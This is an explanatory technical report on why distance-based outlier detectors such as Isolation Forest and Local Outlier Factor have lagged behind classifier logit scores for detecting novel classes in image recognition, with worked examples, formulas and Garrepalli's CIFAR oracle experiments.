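# Why outlier detection has lagged behind classifier logits in open-set image recognition

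## The task, the two kinds of detector and how they are scored

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting images into a fixed set of known classes while flagging any image that shows something else. An image classifier, today usually a deep neural network, learns the known classes from labelled photographs and cannot add new ones after training. A camera trap in a forest might then photograph a moth species missing from the training set, or a self-driving car might film a type of vehicle released after the training images were collected. Without a further check, the classifier gives each of them one of its known labels.

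Two kinds of method provide that check. An outlier detector uses the network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measures how far that list lies from those of the training images. A logit score uses the raw class scores that the classifier already computes. Statisticians have long used outlier detection successfully on ordinary tables of measurements, but *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) reported that it "has not worked well in deep learning". At the time, scores as simple as the largest logit led the field. Distance-based detectors have since overtaken logit scores on many large pretrained networks.

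### Known classes, novel classes and other datasets

A known class has labelled images in the classifier's training set, and a novel class has none. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, explain why an ordinary classifier fails on novel classes. It divides the whole input space into regions, one for each known class, so it assigns every input to a known class, including inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. They give the example of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that separates bicycles from airplanes with a flat boundary. Everything on one side counts as an airplane, and confidence grows with distance from the boundary. The classifier can therefore label an unknown object an airplane with very high confidence, even when the object is far from all the training images.

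Dietterich (2021), in the lectures *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes BugID, a project that identified insects from freshwater streams to judge the health of the water. Its classifier handled 54 classes that mattered to the US Environmental Protection Agency and got about 90% of them right. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and nets also bring up small rocks, leaves and trash. In 2011, a simple estimate of the equal error rate for telling novel classes from the 54 known ones was 20%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, 20% of novel specimens are accepted and 20% of known specimens are rejected. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier until someone dealt with the novel classes.

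More training data would not solve the problem. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of moth photographs, cites an estimate that 86% of land species have not yet been scientifically described. Many described species have no pictures to train on. Of the more than two million in the Catalogue of Life, only 65% have any record in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which pools records from platforms such as iNaturalist. Ecologists also often train a classifier on the checklist of a single region, so a well-documented moth from elsewhere is novel to that classifier. The benchmark's Central American part has 636 known moth species and 1,724 novel ones from the same area and its surroundings.

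The neighbouring field of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag inputs that differ from the training data in any way. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), open-set recognition looks for novel classes within the same domain, while OOD detection covers any foreign input. For ordinary classification, though, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard the two as the same problem, usually tested in different ways.

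The two fields usually build their tests differently, which matters when reading their results. For open-set recognition, researchers split one dataset by class. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard collection of tests, includes CIFAR-6/4, in which the network is trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the other four are held back for testing. For OOD detection, researchers train on one whole dataset and test on others. In Dietterich's example with handwritten digits, the open-set version involves training on the digits 1 to 5 and testing on all ten, whereas in the OOD version the network is trained on the digits and pictures of clothing are then mixed in.

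He considers the OOD version easier, because two datasets differ in how people collected the images as well as in what the images show. He also considers it less realistic, since a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to be given a photograph of a shirt. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, agrees that differences in collection may make OOD tests easier, but notes that nobody had compared the two settings systematically.

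Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, explain the difference using two kinds of shift. Semantic shift is a change in the categories. Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look while the categories stay the same, as when a photograph classifier receives a drawing of a dog. A common test mixes the two by asking a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to reject scenes from another collection called Places. A detector could pass this test by picking up the change in photographic style and still fail to flag a new species. To isolate semantic shift, Wang and colleagues use 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known ones and take the novel ones from a larger edition of ImageNet, with no overlap.

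OOD tests also differ in how closely the novel images resemble the training data. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual division into near-OOD data, which show different classes of a similar kind, and far-OOD data, which differ altogether in content or domain. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the 100 classes of the related dataset CIFAR-100 count as near-OOD, while handwritten digits, house numbers and close-ups of textures count as far-OOD. *Open-Insect* grades its novel images similarly, from moths of neighbouring areas to moths of Australia to insects and spiders that are not moths.

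Yang and colleagues reserve "outlier detection" for finding the odd items in a single, already complete collection, such as stray pictures in a dataset that someone is cleaning. This report uses the term more loosely, as does most work on classifiers. Here, an outlier detector fits a model to images of known classes, then scores each new image by how far it lies from the training data or how few training images lie near it.

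### From image to logits

A classifier of the kind at issue has two parts. The encoder, written E, turns an image x into a feature vector z = E(x). The entries of z are the activations of the layer just before the class scores, and there are often hundreds of them (384 in one network that Dietterich uses as an example). On top of the encoder sits a linear layer with one weight vector w_k for each known class k. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and this raw class score is the logit:

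ℓ_k = w_k·z

A feature with a positive weight for "truck" raises the truck logit whenever it is active, and a feature with a negative weight lowers it. A feature with weight zero has no effect on that logit at all. The softmax function then converts the K logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(ℓ_k) / (e^(ℓ_1) + e^(ℓ_2) + … + e^(ℓ_K))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. Training adjusts the encoder and the weights together to give the correct known class a high probability on the training images, an objective that does not involve novel classes.

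Garrepalli describes a novelty detector as the same encoder followed by a scoring function in place of the linear layer. If an image's score reaches a threshold τ, the system declares the image novel and acts accordingly, for example by raising an alarm. Otherwise it keeps the classifier's answer. Outlier detectors and logit scores can therefore use the same feature vector z from the same network. An outlier detector compares z with the feature vectors of the training images, while a logit score is computed from the products w_k·z. Both are post-hoc detectors, which an engineer can add to a finished network without changing it. Yang and colleagues note that this is useful in practice because retraining a network in production can cost too much to be worthwhile.

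### Why outlier detection looked right

In 1936 Ronald Fisher published measurements, including petal length, of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species: setosa, versicolor and virginica. Dietterich and Guyer use these data to illustrate outlier detection, with versicolor and virginica as the known classes and setosa as the novel one. The versicolor petals are 3.0 to 5.1 cm long and the virginica petals 4.5 to 6.9 cm, while no setosa petal exceeds 1.9 cm, which leaves a gap of more than a centimetre. Any method that measures distance from the training flowers will find this gap without training on any setosa.

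A classifier's own score would do badly on the same flowers. Suppose a linear classifier separates the two known species by petal length alone, labeling flowers with petals shorter than 4.8 cm versicolor and those with longer petals virginica. A setosa with a 1.5 cm petal lies farther on the versicolor side of the boundary than any real versicolor, so it is scored as an exceptionally clear versicolor. The bicycle and airplane example shows the same problem. Anyone who started from examples like these would look for novelty in the measurements themselves and distrust the class scores, which makes the later success of logit scores on images rather odd.

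Broader tests on tabular data gave similar results. Dietterich reports a benchmark by Andrew Emmott and colleagues, who took 19 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and treated one or more classes in each as anomalies. They varied how rare the anomalies were, how hard each one was to spot, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant columns the table contained. They then ran eight detectors on the resulting 11,888 test sets. Distance to the nearest neighbours and the tree-based Isolation Forest did best, and two methods built on support vectors did worst. Garrepalli, citing the 2013 round of that work, names Isolation Forest as the most effective method and Local Outlier Factor as one of its competitors.

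A network's feature vectors may lack two properties of the iris table. Botanists chose its four measurements because they are informative about irises, and the novel species happens to be extreme on two of them. If virginica were the novel species instead, it would be harder to detect, since virginica petals of 4.5 to 5.1 cm do not exceed the longest versicolor petals. Such overlap is common in the field. *CUBE* (2026), a paper on recognising insect species, notes that unknown species often do not look anomalous, and that those from the same locality as known species may share their wing shapes, textures and colours. An outlier detector can find such an insect only if the features capture the small differences between it and the known species.

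### The outlier detectors

The simplest outlier detector is the distance from the new point to the closest training point:

A(z) = min over i of ‖z − z_i‖

Here z_1, …, z_N are the feature vectors of the training images and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. A single stray training image could make a strange region look populated, so the usual version, the k-nearest-neighbour distance, averages the distances to the k nearest training points, with k chosen in advance. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it does depend on the distance being a sensible one. Dietterich lists the ways in which it may not be. A feature that appears twice in the vector counts twice, and correlated features get too much weight for the same reason. Irrelevant features add noise. With many features, most of the space's volume also lies near its edges. The outermost tenth of a ball's radius holds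 27% of its volume in three dimensions and 99.997% in a hundred. Distances between random points then cluster tightly around one value, so near points are not much closer than far ones.

Local Outlier Factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for regions of different density. Some classes form tight clusters and others spread out, so a distance that is alarming in one place is ordinary in another. In the simplified form that Dietterich gives, the score is a ratio:

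LOF(z) ≈ (distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour) / (average distance from those neighbours to their own k-th nearest neighbours)

If a point is 1 away from its k-th neighbour, and the points around it are 0.2 away from theirs, it scores 5. In a looser cluster, where the typical spacing is 1, the same point scores 1, which is normal. The published calculation also smooths the distances by counting the distance to a neighbour as at least that neighbour's own k-th-neighbour distance.

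Isolation Forest, by Liu, Ting and Zhou, does without an explicit distance. It builds a random tree over the training data by picking one feature at random, picking a threshold at random between that feature's smallest and largest value, splitting the data there, and repeating on each half until every point sits alone in its own leaf. A point in a crowd takes many splits to separate from its neighbours. A point off on its own usually takes few. After about a hundred such trees the method has an average depth d̄(z) for any point, and it converts that into a score by comparison with the depth r that one would expect:

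score(z) = 2^(−d̄(z)/r)

If r is 10, a point that typically ends up alone at depth 10 scores 0.5, and one that ends up alone at depth 4 scores about 0.76. A score closer to 1 means the point is more isolated. To score a new image, the method sends its feature vector down the finished trees and records where it comes out. All the thresholds lie inside the range of the training data, so a point far outside that range follows the same branches as one just beyond its edge and gets the same score. A setosa still stands out, since it always takes the short-petal branch, but its score does not reflect how extreme it is.

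The remaining two detectors describe the data with a formula. If P(z) is the probability density of the training data at z, then −log P(z), which information theorists call the surprisal, is large where training points are scarce. The standard choice for P is the multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in several dimensions. It has two parameters, the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Its surprisal for d features is:

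−log P(z) = ½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + ½ log det Σ + (d/2) log 2π

Only the first term depends on z. It is half of a squared distance in which Σ⁻¹ rescales the features so that deviations count more in directions where the training data vary little. As an example, Dietterich draws 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean (2, 2), variances 1 and 4 and covariance 1.5, and fits a Gaussian to them. The fitted mean has a surprisal of 2.2. The point (3, −2) has a surprisal of 9.6 because it is high on the first feature and low on the second, while in the data the two features tend to increase together. A point at about (3, 5.8), just as far from the mean in a straight line, would score only about 4.3 by the same formula, since it deviates in the direction in which the data spread.

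A classifier's feature vectors form several clusters, one or more per class, and a single bell curve fits them badly. One remedy is to fit a separate Gaussian to each known class and to take the smallest surprisal over the classes. That requires a full covariance matrix for every class, and with hundreds of features and limited images per class the matrices are hard to estimate and to invert. Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the version that became standard. They subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class, pool all the residuals, and compute one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The Mahalanobis score is then the distance to the nearest class mean:

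M²(z) = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

With a shared Σ, the other terms of the Gaussian surprisal are the same for every class and image, so the Mahalanobis score ranks images exactly as the smallest class surprisal would. The square of M, used here, gives the same ranking as M itself. When the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the squared difference from the class mean on each feature, divided by that feature's variance and summed over all features.

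### The logit scores

The maximum softmax probability, max p_k, is the oldest logit score for deep networks. If the classifier's most probable class gets only 40%, the image may well belong to none of the known classes. The score takes almost no extra computation and doesn't require the training data.

Softmax discards information about the size of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Suppose there are two known classes, and one image has logits (10, 2) while another has (4, −4). The gap is 8 for both images, so the maximum softmax probability is 0.9997 for both. The maximum logit, max ℓ_k, still distinguishes them, since it is 10 for the first image and 4 for the second. A low maximum logit suggests a novel class. Softmax also flattens out near 1, so gaps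 of 8 and 16 give maximum probabilities that differ by less than a thousandth.

The energy score sits close to the maximum logit. It uses the logarithm of the denominator of the softmax, the log-sum-exp:

LSE(z) = log(e^(ℓ_1) + … + e^(ℓ_K))

The energy is −LSE(z), the negative log-sum-exp of the logits, and Yang and colleagues describe treating inputs with low energy as known and those with high energy as novel. The largest exponential tends to dominate the sum, so LSE(z) is usually close to the maximum logit. It is never smaller than that logit and never exceeds it by more than log K, where K is the number of classes. For logits of 10 and 2, it is 10.0003. The two scores differ more when several classes have logits near the maximum, because these raise LSE(z) without changing the maximum.

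Wang and colleagues call the maximum logit and the energy "magnitude aware" because both grow with the length of the feature vector z. The maximum softmax probability also depends on that length, although they count it among the scores that are not sensitive to it. Doubling z doubles every logit and therefore every gap between logits, which changes the softmax probability. However, any part of the increase that all classes share has no effect on the softmax probability, and once the probability is close to 1, it hardly changes as the gaps grow.

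A trick from an early OOD method called ODIN shows how closely these scores are related. Divide all logits by a large number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. For large T the exponentials are nearly linear, and the largest probability comes out as roughly

1/K + (ℓ_max − ℓ_mean) / (K·T)

where ℓ_max is the largest logit and ℓ_mean the average of all K. The ranking of images then depends only on how far the best logit stands above the average one. Dietterich and Guyer found that in their network the weights of each feature, summed over the classes, come to almost exactly zero. In such a network the average logit is also about zero, and the heated softmax ranks images as the maximum logit does. (ODIN itself also makes a small change to the image before scoring it, which this calculation leaves out.)

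### AUROC and FPR95

Every detector so far gives scores on its own scale, and novel images score higher on some detectors and lower on others. To compare detectors, researchers flip signs where necessary so that a higher score always means "more novel", then use measures that depend only on how the scores rank the images.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel image gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give known images the higher scores. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, the one at which 95% of known images are accepted as known. It is the share of novel images that are also accepted as known, so lower values are better.

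An invented example shows how AUROC and FPR95 differ. Suppose 20 known images have novelty scores from 1 to 20, one at each whole number, and five novel images score 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. The novel images score higher than 12, 18, 19, 20 and 20 known images respectively, so 89 of the 100 pairs of known and novel images are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 0.89. The lowest threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, or 19 of the 20, is just above 19. Two of the five novel images, at 12.5 and 18.5, fall below it and are wrongly accepted, so FPR95 is 40%.

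Now suppose another detector gives the known images the same scores but puts one novel image at 9.5 and the other four above 20. It orders 9 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 89 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is also 0.89. But it accepts only one of the five novel images as known, so FPR95 drops to 20%. AUROC does not distinguish the second detector's one bad mistake from the first's several mild ones.

The measure's name is also ambiguous, because "positives" can refer to either the known or the novel images. In the usual definition, which Yang and colleagues follow, they are the known images. In his lectures, Dietterich instead treats the novel images as the positives. He sets the threshold to catch 95% of them and measures how many known images raise false alarms. He calls this version the most relevant to safety. With only five novel images, catching 95% means catching all five. The first detector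 then has to flag every image scoring above 12.5, which raises false alarms on 8 of the 20 known images (40%). The second has to flag every image scoring 9.5 or higher, which raises false alarms on 11 of the 20 (55%). The second detector is therefore clearly worse under Dietterich's convention, although it is clearly better under the usual one.

An engineer also needs different information to set the threshold in each version. Dietterich points out that limiting false alarms requires only the scores of known images, which a validation set supplies, but guaranteeing a catch rate requires an estimate of how novel images will score, and by definition nobody has labelled examples of those. Open-set recognition must also tell the known classes apart, so papers usually report classification accuracy on the known images alongside the detection figures.

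### An invented example with three features

An outlier detector and a logit score can disagree about the same feature vectors, as in this toy network with made-up numbers. The network has two known classes and three features. The class means are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). The features are uncorrelated, with variances 1, 1 and 0.04 in both classes. The weight vectors are (1, −1, 0) for the first class and (−1, 1, 0) for the second.

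The first two features distinguish the classes. The third responds to something in the background and barely varied in training because all the photographs came from similar settings. Since its mean is the same in both classes, it is useless for classification and has weight zero in both logits.

The first of three new images shows an object of the first known class against an odd background, with z = (4, 0, 1). The second shows a novel object that activates both class features weakly, with z = (1, 1, 0). The last shows a different novel object that activates the first class's feature fully and drives the third feature far out of its usual range, with z = (4, 0, 3).

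For the known object the logits are 4 − 0 = 4 and −4 + 0 = −4, so the maximum logit is 4. The nearest class mean is (4, 0, 0). The object differs from it only on the third feature, by 1, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1²/0.04 = 25. The first novel object has logits 0 and 0. It differs from (4, 0, 0) by 3 and 1 on features of variance 1, so its squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10, and by symmetry it is equally far from the other mean. The second novel object has the same logits as the known one, and its squared distance is 3²/0.04 = 225.

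| Image | z | Max logit | Max softmax | Log-sum-exp | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known object | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.9997 | 4.0003 | 0 |
| Known object, odd background | (4, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.9997 | 4.0003 | 25 |
| First novel object | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Second novel object | (4, 0, 3) | 4 | 0.9997 | 4.0003 | 225 |

The maximum logit easily detects the first novel object but misses the second, which has exactly the same score as a typical known object, so no threshold can separate the two. The other two logit scores can't separate them either. The Mahalanobis score easily detects the second novel object, but it gives the harmless known image a higher score (25) than the first novel object (10). Any threshold low enough to catch both novel objects therefore also flags the known image.

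How much that harms detection depends on the test images. If the known images follow a Gaussian with these variances, 95% of them have a squared distance below about 7.8 and only about 2% exceed 10. The Mahalanobis score would then work very well, with only rare false alarms caused by unusual backgrounds. It works less well when backgrounds vary more in photographs taken after training than they did in the training photographs. Many known images then have squared distances above 10, and the score can't distinguish the first novel object from them.

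The small variance of the third feature causes this, because dividing by 0.04 multiplies every squared background deviation by 25. If the variance had been 1, the squared distances would have been 1 for the known object and 10 and 9 for the novel ones, and the Mahalanobis score would have put all three in the right order. Changing the variances would not help the maximum logit with the second novel object, because a feature with weight zero does not affect the logits.

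## Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor on a classifier's features

An outlier detector may miss a novel image because the encoder's feature vector contains no trace of the novelty, or because the detector fails to use a trace that is there. Garrepalli complains that most papers changed both how they trained the encoder and how they scored novelty, so nobody could tell which change had helped. The study, which grew out of a 2020 master's thesis supervised by Dietterich and Alan Fern, measures the two separately.

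### The experiment

The encoder was a ResNet34, a standard convolutional network whose last layer before the class scores has 512 features. Garrepalli trained it on CIFAR-10, with six classes known and four novel, and on CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 novel. The results are averaged over five networks per dataset, each with a different draw of known and novel classes. Each network used 60% of the known images for training and 20% for validation. The test set combined the remaining 20% with an equal number of novel images.

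The logit scores and the outlier detectors used the same network. For Isolation Forest, Garrepalli built a separate forest for each class and gave each image the lowest of its scores, so an image counted as novel only if it scored as unusual in every forest. A single forest for all classes would have had to be impractically large to perform as well. Garrepalli ran Local Outlier Factor on all the classes together.

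To find out how much information about novelty the features contain, Garrepalli trained an "oracle" detector on labelled examples of the novel classes, which no real detector would have. The oracle is a random forest, a supervised classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. Garrepalli trained it to tell known from novel classes using feature vectors from the validation images, then tested it on other images of the same classes. If it succeeds, the features must contain information about novelty. Garrepalli also trained the encoder itself on all the classes, including the novel ones, and trained an oracle on those features.

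These are the AUROCs for networks trained with the usual softmax loss:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.734 | 0.675 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.443 | 0.441 |
| Oracle | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, encoder trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

Isolation Forest was barely better than guessing on CIFAR-100, and Local Outlier Factor was worse than guessing on both datasets. The 95% confidence intervals for Local Outlier Factor are about ±0.015, so an unlucky draw of classes does not explain its result.

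### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

Local Outlier Factor had an AUROC of 0.441, meaning it gave the known image the higher novelty score in 56% of pairs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC only to 0.559, still far below that of the maximum logit. An engineer would also need labelled novel images to know whether to reverse it, because the right direction can change with the training loss. When Garrepalli trained the CIFAR-10 network with a different loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, Local Outlier Factor scored 0.553 without reversal.

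With hundreds of features, a tiny difference in spread can push a detector's AUROC below 0.5. Suppose that 512 independent Gaussian features each have variance 1 among known images, and that the novelty score is the squared distance from the mean. Known images then score 512 on average, with a standard deviation of 32. If novel images have the same mean but a standard deviation 1% smaller on every feature, they score about 502 on average, and the AUROC drops to about 0.41. With only two features, it would be 0.495. Real features are correlated, which weakens the effect, and Garrepalli did not measure whether novel images varied less.

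*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another way novel images can get low novelty scores. Some training images have extreme feature vectors, which lie closer to those of near-OOD images than to those of other known-class images. A detector based on distance to training neighbours therefore gives these novel images scores like those of known images.

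Another possible cause is how the outlier detectors were fitted. Garrepalli fitted them to the validation set, which contained as many novel images as known ones for use by the oracle. The description does not make clear whether Local Outlier Factor was fitted to all of these images. If it was, novel test images had neighbours from their own class, which would lower their scores. Dietterich's (2021) talk on the same experiments, *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, makes this less likely, because it lists removing the novel classes from the training and validation data as a step before ordinary scoring.

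### Does a classifier discard what a detector needs?

There is good theoretical reason to expect a classifier's features to be poor for outlier detection. Naming one of K classes takes only log₂ K bits, rounded up, which is 3 bits for six classes and 7 for 80. Training rewards the network only for predicting an image's class, so Garrepalli expects a classifier to remove information until little remains beyond what separates its known classes. But detecting a novel class seems to require a model of what the known images look like, including aspects that don't help distinguish the known classes.

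By this argument, logit scores should fail too. Dietterich wrote "This should not work" on his slide about them, then added that, surprisingly, they work fairly well. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) goes further, arguing that neither a classifier's outputs nor its features can, in principle, show whether an input belongs to a known class, because the classifier learns everything on the assumption that it does.

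The oracle results contradict this strong version. If the features contained no information about novelty, the oracle's AUROC would be about 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.905, even though the encoder's training data included none of the four novel classes. Training the encoder on all ten classes raised it to 0.987, which supports a weaker version, that the ordinary encoder had lost some of this information. But that loss was the smaller part of the problem. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit scored 0.129 below the oracle, while the oracle's scores on the two encoders differed by 0.082. On CIFAR-100, the differences were 0.072 and 0.020.

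The information can survive because the count of bits is only a minimum, and the loss does not penalise a network for keeping more. Dietterich wonders whether researchers are "just getting lucky" with very large networks. Once such a network fits its training labels, the loss and the gradients that change the weights are close to zero, so training may stall before the network removes the extra information. He offers this as a question and says that there is no theory. He also observes that better classifiers make simple scores like the maximum logit work better, which runs against the information-loss argument because one would expect better classifiers to be more specialised.

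Information loss does hurt outlier detection when a novel class closely resembles a known one and the classifier has few classes to separate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network reached 95% accuracy, but separating cats from vehicles doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs. When it was given images of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats in a plot of the two main directions of variation, and the Mahalanobis score got an AUROC of 0.537.

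Garrepalli also tried to prevent the loss. A hybrid network has a second output that must rebuild the image from the feature vector, and its training loss adds the reconstruction error, multiplied by a weight λ, to the classification loss. The features then have to retain more of the image. (Networks trained on reconstruction alone did poorly on CIFAR-10.) If missing information were the main trouble with outlier detectors, the hybrid features should have helped them:

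| Detector | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, hybrid | CIFAR-100, softmax | CIFAR-100, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.593 | 0.491 | 0.510 | 0.462 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.441 | 0.413 |
| Oracle | 0.905 | 0.983 | 0.789 | 0.825 |

The oracle improved a good deal and the maximum logit a little, but the outlier detectors showed no improvement. Isolation Forest's apparent drop on CIFAR-10 has a confidence interval of ±0.125, so it may not be real. Dietterich cautions that the hybrid network's λ was tuned on labelled test data, which probably inflates its results.

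The oracle's training and test images show the same novel classes, so on CIFAR-10 it can learn to recognise the four novel classes themselves. Its success shows that the features contain information about these particular classes, but a detector without labels may have no way of finding it. Garrepalli calls the oracle's AUROC an upper limit for better scores, but this is too strong because a different supervised classifier might reach a higher AUROC on the same features.

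The gap between logit scores and the ideal is quite uncertain because it depends heavily on the choice of oracle. Garrepalli trained a second kind of oracle, which learns to name each known class and treats all novel images as one extra class. On the CIFAR-10 features from the yes-or-no loss, it scored 0.786, while the oracle that only separates known from novel images scored 0.895. The maximum logit scored 0.767 on the same features, which is 0.019 below one oracle and 0.128 below the other. The outlier detectors fell well short of both oracles, with Isolation Forest scoring 0.604 and Local Outlier Factor 0.553.

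### Distances between points with many features

Both outlier detectors had performed well on tables with far fewer than 512 columns. The best-known result on the effect of having many features is a theorem in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, which Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues published in 1999. It concerns the distances from a query point to a fixed number of data points as the number of features grows. If the variation in these distances, relative to their average, shrinks to zero, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1.

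The proof starts by dividing every distance by the average distance. Under the theorem's condition, each of these ratios converges to 1, so the largest and smallest ratios also converge to 1, and so does the largest divided by the smallest.

Independent features that all have the same distribution satisfy the condition. The squared distance between two points is a sum of independent terms, one per feature, so its mean grows in proportion to the number of features d, while its standard deviation grows only like √d. For Gaussian features, the standard deviation of the distance between two random points is about 52% of the mean when d = 2 and about 3% when d = 512. In Beyer and colleagues' simulations, the contrast between near and far points faded with as few as 10 to 15 features.

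They add that nearest neighbours can still be meaningful in high dimensions. If the features depend strongly on one another, the data effectively occupy only a few dimensions, and the theorem's condition can fail. If the data form clusters and the query point falls inside one of them, that cluster is clearly nearer than the others, even though the order of the points within it means little. Classifier features are correlated and cluster by class, so the theorem does not necessarily make distances in feature space meaningless. But a novel image may fall outside every cluster, where the guarantee for clustered data does not apply.

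### Irrelevant features

High dimensionality causes worse problems than concentration. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) object that people group several distinct difficulties under the "curse of dimensionality", including concentration and irrelevant features that hide relevant ones. Their tutorial of the same year, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, uses simulations to separate these two.

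One experiment used 100,000 points drawn from a Gaussian distribution and one outlier placed two standard deviations from the mean on every feature. Local Outlier Factor picked out the outlier more clearly as the number of features grew, despite the concentration of distances. A second experiment used 100 features, with the outlier deviating on only some of them and taking ordinary random values on the rest. The irrelevant features could then mask the outlier.

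A rough calculation shows how strong the masking is. With d independent features of variance 1, the squared distance of an ordinary point from the mean is d on average, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A feature on which the outlier deviates by two standard deviations contributes 4 to its squared distance, where an ordinary feature contributes 1 on average. If r features deviate, the outlier therefore stands out by

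3r / √(2d)

standard deviations. If all features deviate, r equals d and the expression grows with d. If only five do, the outlier stands out by 4.7 standard deviations when d = 5, by 1.1 when d = 100 and by 0.5 when d = 512. Nothing about the outlier has changed along the way except the number of features that have nothing to do with it.

The same 1/√d appears in work on image anomalies. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) cites a proof that, in a simplified Gaussian setting, the gap between a detector's true and false positive rates shrinks as 1/√d when a representation has d attributes. *No Free Lunch* (2023) concludes that adding attributes to a representation makes anomalies in any single attribute harder to detect. Garrepalli's results with hybrid features fit this rather well, since the outlier detectors did no better with these features even though the oracle confirmed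 that they contained more information.

General-purpose outlier detection has not solved these problems either. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) calls truly high-dimensional problems still very difficult, and *DOD* (2025), which proposes a new detector for such data, describes many established detectors as ineffective on it.

### Random splits

Isolation Forest doesn't compute distances, but it also performs worse with many features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* (2020), which applied the method to a network's features for medical photographs, assumes that anomalous points have extreme values on certain features. With hundreds of features, however, most ordinary points are extreme on at least one. Zimek and colleagues calculate that the probability of a point staying within three standard deviations of the mean on every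 feature is 97% for 10 independent normal features, 76% for 100 and 7% for 1,000. The same formula gives 25% for 512 features, so three in four ordinary images would have at least one extreme value.

Each path through a tree also tests very few of the 512 features. A random tree that isolates 400 points has an average depth of about 11, so a typical path tests at most about 11 features. If five features reveal the novelty, only about one path in ten tests any of them. A path is much less likely to detect an unusual combination of values. For example, two features might always be nearly equal in known images, both ranging from 0 to 10, while a novel image has the values 8 and 2. Neither value is unusual on its own. To isolate the image by this mismatch, a path has to split on both features, and only about one in 2,400 paths of 11 random splits does so.

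Isolation Forest's main limitation is that it has no information about which features matter. Splitting on one feature at a time is a lesser problem, since the oracle, a standard random forest, does the same and reached 0.905 on the same CIFAR-10 features. The oracle uses the labels to choose its features and thresholds, whereas Isolation Forest chooses them at random. The maximum logit has a partial substitute for this information, because the weights in each logit reflect which features separate the known classes.

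Some researchers responded by moving the outlier detector to another part of the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) runs Isolation Forest on the network's output, after the class weights have been applied. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead fits outlier detectors to several intermediate layers and selects the best layer for each image.

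### Features trained for distance

Another option is to train the encoder so that distances between its outputs mean something. The triplet loss does this with three training images at a time: an anchor A, a second image P of the same class and an image N of a different class. With d(·,·) as the distance between two feature vectors, the loss is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

The triplet loss is zero only when the anchor is closer to P than to N by at least the margin α. Ordinary softmax training has no such term. It requires the correct class's logit to be the largest, which still leaves a lot of freedom in how the images of a class are arranged in feature space.

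Of the features Garrepalli tried on CIFAR-10, these gave both outlier detectors their best results. Isolation Forest improved from 0.593 to 0.679 and Local Outlier Factor from 0.443 to 0.660. Garrepalli's explanation is that both detectors rely on distance: Local Outlier Factor uses it directly, and Isolation Forest's scores are related to the sum of the absolute differences between two points' features. An encoder and a detector should therefore suit each other.

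A comparison within the triplet network supports this. Garrepalli also took features from the layer just before the final one, to which the triplet loss does not apply directly. The oracle that names the classes scored higher on this earlier layer (0.818) than on the final one (0.775), so the earlier layer apparently contained more information about novelty. But Isolation Forest scored only 0.428 there, and Local Outlier Factor 0.462. Both detectors did much better on the final layer, where there was apparently less information but in an arrangement that suited them better. Part of this gain could come from the fact that Garrepalli also pushed the final feature vectors towards length 1, rather than from the triplet loss.

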